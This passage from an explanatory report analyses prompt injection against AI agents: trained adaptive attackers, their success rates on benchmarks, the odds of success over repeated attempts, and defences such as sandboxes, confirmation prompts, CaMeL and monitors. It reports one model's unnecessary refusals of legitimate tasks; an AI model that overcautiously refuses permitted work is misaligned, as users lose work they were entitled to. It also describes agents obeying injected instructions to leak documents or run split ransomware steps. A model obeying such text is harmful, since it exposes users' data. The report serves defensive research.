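Yin and colleagues solved this by training one attacker against increasingly hard targets, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra. Before each stage, they froze the attacker and checked that it could beat the next target at least occasionally. The tasks and training method stayed the same across stages.

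The attacker's success depended heavily on the sequence of models it trained against. An attacker that moved directly from GPT-5-nano to Terra had an ASR of 1.6% within ten attempts, compared with 45.0% when it trained against Luna in between. Starting with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, also worked poorly. An attacker could easily learn to beat it, but after further training against Luna it succeeded in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for one that had started with GPT-5-nano.

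Yin and colleagues also tested the finished attacker on models it had not trained against. All the results below are for AgentDyn. The second column shows whether the attacker trained against that model, and the last two show the share of injections that succeeded and the share of cases in which at least one of ten injections succeeded.

| Model | In the attacker's training | Static attack | One attempt | Ten attempts |
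|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | Not given | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | Not given | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | No | 0.0% | 6.7% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | No | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | No | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
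| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | No | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

Six of the seven models outside the attacker's training had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0% under the static attack. When the trained attacker had up to ten attempts, their ASRs ranged from 21.8% to 95.4%, and the static results did not predict which models would be more vulnerable. The attacker did not need to query these models beforehand, so someone can attack an application without knowing which model powers it.

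A low score in the table may not last if the attacker trains further against that model. When Yin and colleagues continued training the attacker against Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, its ASR within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta had reported that the newer Muse Spark 1.3 was more resistant to prompt injection. It did resist both the original and the retrained attacker better than 1.2 did, but the retrained attacker still reached 73.9% against it without any further training.

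Attacks learned on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks also worked on AgentDojo. Within ten attempts, the attacker trained against Luna succeeded against Luna in 72.5% of AgentDojo cases, and the attacker trained against Terra succeeded against Terra in 29.9%. The Terra success rate ranged from 17.7% in the office workspace to 91.4% in the Slack workspace.

The scores for one and ten attempts also contain some information about where an agent fails. If sᵢ is the chance that a single injection succeeds on case i, and attempts on the same case are independent, the share of cases that fall within k attempts is

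ASR@k = average over i of [1 − (1 − sᵢ)ᵏ]

The attacker succeeds against Terra in 18.3% of attempts overall, and in 45.0% of cases at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every case had the same 18.3% chance per attempt, the second figure would be about 87%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in some cases, while Terra nearly always resists this attacker in others. Those other cases aren't necessarily safe, since a different attacker might succeed in them.

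### Safeguards, harnesses and the reward

Yin and colleagues tested the commercial models through their developers' public APIs, so the results include any filtering the developers apply there. An outside test cannot separate that filtering from the model's own behaviour. The benchmark does not include protections that an application may add, such as asking the user to confirm a payment. The table mostly covers cheaper or faster versions of models, and it omits all Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

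DTaP-Bench allows a rough comparison that does include Anthropic. Its injections are fixed, so the attacker cannot revise a failed one.

| Model | Software running the agent | ASR on DTaP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | QwenAgent | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 20.8% |

The Claude figure comes from the benchmark's developers, and the other two come from *SecPO*. Each model ran in different software, which can change the prompts, the available tools and the checks on each action, so the table is weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. *SecPO* reports that its defended 27-billion-parameter model matches GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo against an attacker with 800 attempts, and describes GPT-5.5 as having several proprietary defences.

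These scores should also be read alongside usefulness. In *SecPO*'s test, Claude Opus 5, a newer model that Anthropic has promoted for its resistance to prompt injection, completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's clean tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, a far smaller model, completed 71.7%. *SecPO* attributes much of Opus 5's shortfall to unnecessary refusals, which AgentDyn exposes because its tasks depend on third-party instructions.

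None of these scores can isolate the effect of a security penalty in the reward. A commercial model's ASR reflects its general ability, its other training, the attacks its developer collected, any filters around it and the software that runs it. Developers do not release a second version of the model that differs only in its reward. Among research methods, PIPETTE's results under adaptive attack reflect the gated reward together with examples of careful reasoning, a reward for that reasoning and a score for individual tokens. SecPO shows that an agent can become robust to strong adaptive attacks without any reward.

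To measure the penalty's contribution, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same attacked tasks, once with the reward U(1 − V) and once with U alone, and then test both versions against the same adaptive attacker. Mou and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but their control agent saw no attacks during training, so the 1.83-point gain on unseen strategies includes the effects of both the penalty and training on attacked tasks. The comparison also used static attacks and only one small model.

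## Risks that remain after training

Even with a very low attack success rate (ASR), an attacker who keeps trying can have good odds of succeeding. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. There are also some harms that the reward doesn't measure.

### What 1% means for a persistent attacker

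Suppose the email agent forwards the tax documents in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and about a 63% chance in 100. If better training cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63% again. The attempts don't all have to target the same person. At the 1% rate, an attacker who sends one email to each of 100 users has the same 63% chance of getting at least one user's documents.

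A published attack success rate (ASR) is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average ASR of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect injections. According to the article, this is the share of attack attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

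### Why attempts are not independent

The next table compares published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models with the formula's predictions based on the single-attempt rate. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
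|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every measured rate is lower than the prediction, probably because some cases are much easier to attack than others, as with GPT-5.6 Terra. Suppose an injection has a 10% chance of succeeding in one case out of ten and no chance in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of cases, rather than the 63% expected if every case had a 1% chance. If a user's inbox is one of the easy cases, though, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

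Repeating the same prompt helps an attacker less than trying new ones. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, obeyed several styles of prompt injection. They estimated from these measurements that an attacker making ten attempts in the most effective style would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The estimate fell to 93.6% if the attacker sent the same prompt each time.

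Repeated attacks succeed more often when attackers learn from their failures. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, the swarm succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. If each scenario had a fixed chance of success per attempt, the rate within 320 attempts could be no higher than about 28%. The observed rate exceeds that limit by only six scenarios out of 100, so chance could explain the difference.

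Another comparison is more convincing. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the swarm succeeded within 150 attempts in 65% of scenarios when it started each one afresh, and in 95% when it could save strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. An attacker who breaks into one user's agent can evidently learn something useful for attacking another user's.

A developer can directly measure how much an attacker gains from seeing the results of its earlier attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this for jailbreaks. It compares the success rate of an attacker that sees those results with the rate expected from independent repeats of its first attempt. Neither rate accounts for the provider's response. A provider that notices many similar emails can block them or retrain the agent, which lowers the attacker's chances in later attempts.

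### Harms outside the reward

A security penalty applies only when the grader flags a violation. Training can exploit the grader's mistakes, and even a perfect grader can enforce only the developer's definition of a violation.

False information in an email can cause harm even if the email contains no instructions for the agent. Suppose one of the twelve emails appears to come from the user's accountant and falsely says that the tax filing deadline has been extended by a month. The agent reports this in its summary, and the user files late. The agent completed the task and made no unauthorised tool call, so U is 1 and V is 0. The gated reward is therefore 1, and training would make the same behaviour more likely.

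If the developer planted false statements in the training tasks and penalised agents for repeating them, the agents could learn to distrust all their email. The grader could identify the false statements only because the developer had planted them, and an agent often has nothing in the inbox to check them against. It may be more practical to reward the agent for saying who made each claim, so that the user can decide whether to believe it.

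An attacker can also spread harm over several permitted actions. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each is a routine administrative task, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. If the attacker gets the agent to do them in three separate sessions, each rollout contains one ordinary action, so a grader that checks for harm will find none.

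The test uses harmless injection tasks because a model might refuse a request that looks dangerous, such as forwarding tax documents, and this can hide how readily it obeys tool results in general. In one scenario, the agent is booking a tutoring session when it receives an injected instruction to record some vital signs in a health tracker. With up to 320 attempts, the swarm got Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to make the unrelated tool call in 99% of scenarios. Recording the vital signs is an unauthorised action, but a penalty based on a list of harmful outcomes would not apply to it.

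New tools create a similar gap, because the danger of a tool call depends on the system around it. NVIDIA's red team explains in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that an agent with no command line can still cause code to run if it can write to a configuration file that another program later executes. A simulated workspace may not contain that other program, in which case the same edit would count as safe in training but be a serious breach in deployment.

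Finally, the user's request may be too broad to settle what is authorised. Suppose the user asks the agent to deal with anything urgent in the inbox, and someone writing as the user's accountant asks for last year's tax documents. Sending them might be what the user wants, but it would be disastrous if the sender were an impostor, and the genuine and fake emails could be identical apart from the address. OpenAI advises users to give narrow instructions, which avoids the problem but makes the agent less convenient.

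*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) uses the same rule as PIPETTE's reasoning check, which lets outside data fill in the details of an authorised task but not add to it. That rule works well when the request names an action and a recipient. The paper excludes cases where users tell an agent to carry out whatever outside content says, because those users have let that content determine what the agent does.

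### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and that it aimed to keep making attacks harder. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

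In March 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should limit what a manipulated agent can do, since some manipulation will succeed. It compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employer doesn't expect the worker to catch every one, so the employer sets rules for the worker and has other systems cap the refunds and flag likely phishing emails.

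ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when it is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and looks for another way to do the task.

This seems the right way to think about the problem, because it doesn't depend on training ever reducing the attack success rate to zero. But the comparison with human workers understates the risk from agents, because a fraudster has to deceive each worker separately, while an injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on thousands of others.

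### Why lower rates still matter

When an attack targets many people at once, a lower attack success rate (ASR) means fewer victims. If an attacker sends one injection to each of 10,000 users, an ASR of 1% produces about 100 victims and an ASR of 0.2% about 20. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Schneier on Security gives 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, so the choice of model can change this share tenfold.

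The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. A zero success rate can also depend on the attacker. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment, but VentureBeat reports that in a later test, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks.

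With stronger defences, attackers also need more attempts or more money to succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which teams attacked an email assistant protected by various detectors. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against a language-model judge. These detectors work outside the model, but training the model can also make attacks more expensive. The genetic search in *SecPO* cost about $35 per successful attack against the trained agent, far more than the few dollars requested in the fake Python library attack. An attacker seeking so little would lose money unless the same injection worked on many people, which is possible.

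The gains also shrink as attackers get better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of scenarios when a swarm of the same model made 150 attack attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm, the same Flash model resisted only 34%. An agent's attack success rate is therefore likely to rise if its developer stops retraining it.

### Permissions, sandboxes and confirmation

Controls outside the model restrict what a hijacked agent can do. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, so one that summarises email can read the inbox but not send messages. A sandbox isolates the agent's programs from the rest of the computer and can block network connections to all but approved addresses.

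NVIDIA's red team found that these restrictions slowed its attacks considerably. Strict network rules forced the testers to do everything through the agent and keep it cooperating, which made the attacks less reliable. The testers still persuaded agents to reveal passwords in the chat, so NVIDIA advises keeping secrets where the agent cannot read them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an agent compromised by prompt injection can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

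Asking the user for confirmation covers actions that the agent sometimes needs to take, such as sending an email. It depends on the user reading each request, and a hijacked agent can ask repeatedly. If the user wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests, and each decision is independent, ten such requests have a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully hijacked agent that faced a human reviewer and no other control. Even when the reviewer never tired, the agent got a severe action approved in 92.6% of runs. Under their standard assumptions about fatigue, the figure was 100%, but automatically denying every request after the first in a task reduced it to 17.3%. The reviewers were simulated, so the exact rates mean little, but a limit on requests is sensible and easy to implement.

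### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from some of the researchers behind AgentDojo, prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The steps for the email summary would be as follows.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the unread messages, has them summarised and shows the user the result.
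2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against a security policy.

The attacker's email reaches only the second model, which cannot call a tool or change the program. The attacker can therefore use the email to alter the text of the summary, but not to add a step that forwards the tax documents.

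Planning in advance doesn't work for some tasks. An agent that has to follow a checkout page's instructions doesn't know its next step until it reads the page. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* offers a compromise called SARA, which lets the agent read everything and then checks whether the user's request supports each consequential tool call. Its attack success rate was at most 0.63% in the four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. But SARA has to interpret what the user meant, and the paper does not assume its interpretation is always correct.

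### Comparing CaMeL with a trained agent

He and colleagues also tested CaMeL on Qwen3-4B, using the same five static attacks on AgentDojo as for PIPETTE. The table gives the averages.

| Defence | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

The trained agent looks better in every column. He et al. attribute CaMeL's lower utility to legitimate tool calls that it blocks because they depend on what the agent has read. On these tasks and attacks, PIPETTE is clearly the more useful defence.

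But the ASRs don't show which defence offers the stronger guarantee. PIPETTE's 0.48% is an estimate of how often the agent obeys five particular styles of injection. A sixth style might work much more often, and adaptive attacks did raise the ASR of PIPETTE's other agents. CaMeL's protection depends on the plan, the policy and the software that enforces them. If these are correct, an attacker can't make the agent forward the documents by rewording the email, however many times they try. CaMeL's 1.71% ASR shows that this protection did not cover every injection task in the benchmark. For example, an injection can still succeed by changing data that the policy allows the agent to use.

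Aljumaily and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 13 office and industrial tasks, comparing warnings in its prompt with a monitor, a program that allows only the tool calls each task needs. For each defence, they calculated the attack success rate (ASR) over repeated attempts for an attacker who uses whichever of several fixed styles works best against it.

| Defence | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
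|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Warning and markers around tool results | 44% | 52% | 60% |
| Monitor | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The model itself was no safer with the monitor in place, and it tried to make the attacker's tool call in 84% of runs. All the successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report on pressure readings and the injection made it write a false one. More attempts could not make attacks succeed on the other 12 tasks. Neither of the first two defences involves security training. A well-trained agent would start with a much lower attack success rate, but that rate could still grow with the number of attempts, because the agent's protection also depends on how the model responds.

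How many attacks a monitor stops depends on its rules. Of 33 attacks that worked with no defence, a simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27, and a first version of checks on the details of each call would have let through 18. The strictest monitor let through one.

### The email example with both layers

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the twelve unread messages. The developer has trained the agent with the gated reward, given it read-only access to the inbox, and used the trained model for both roles in CaMeL. The table shows how each layer affects several possible failures.

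| What could go wrong | Security training | Controls outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar injection asks for the tax documents | Usually stops it | Stop it, because the plan has no step that sends anything |
| An unfamiliar injection asks for the tax documents | May fail | Stop it in the same way |
| An injection asks for a message from the bank to be left out of the summary | May stop it | Miss it, because the summary is a permitted output |
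| An email gives a false filing deadline | Misses it | Miss it |
| With no attacker involved, the agent tries to delete old messages | May stop it, if training penalised such actions | Stop it, because access is read-only |

The third row shows why the developer should still train a model that has strong controls around it. The controls limit where data can go but don't check whether the summary is complete. The user's best protection against the false deadline is to call the accountant.

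If the user asks the agent to deal with anything urgent, the agent needs permission to send email and cannot plan its replies before it reads the messages. The developer can require the user's confirmation before the agent sends anything. If the agent obeys an injection in 1% of attempts and the user wrongly approves 10% of the resulting requests, the attacker gets the documents in 0.1% of attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, confirmation reduces the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to 9.5%.

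That calculation assumes the agent and the user make mistakes independently. They may not, because a message that convinces the agent it comes from the accountant could easily convince the user too. The confirmation request should therefore show the recipient's actual address and the names of the attached files, taken from the tool call rather than the agent's description of it.
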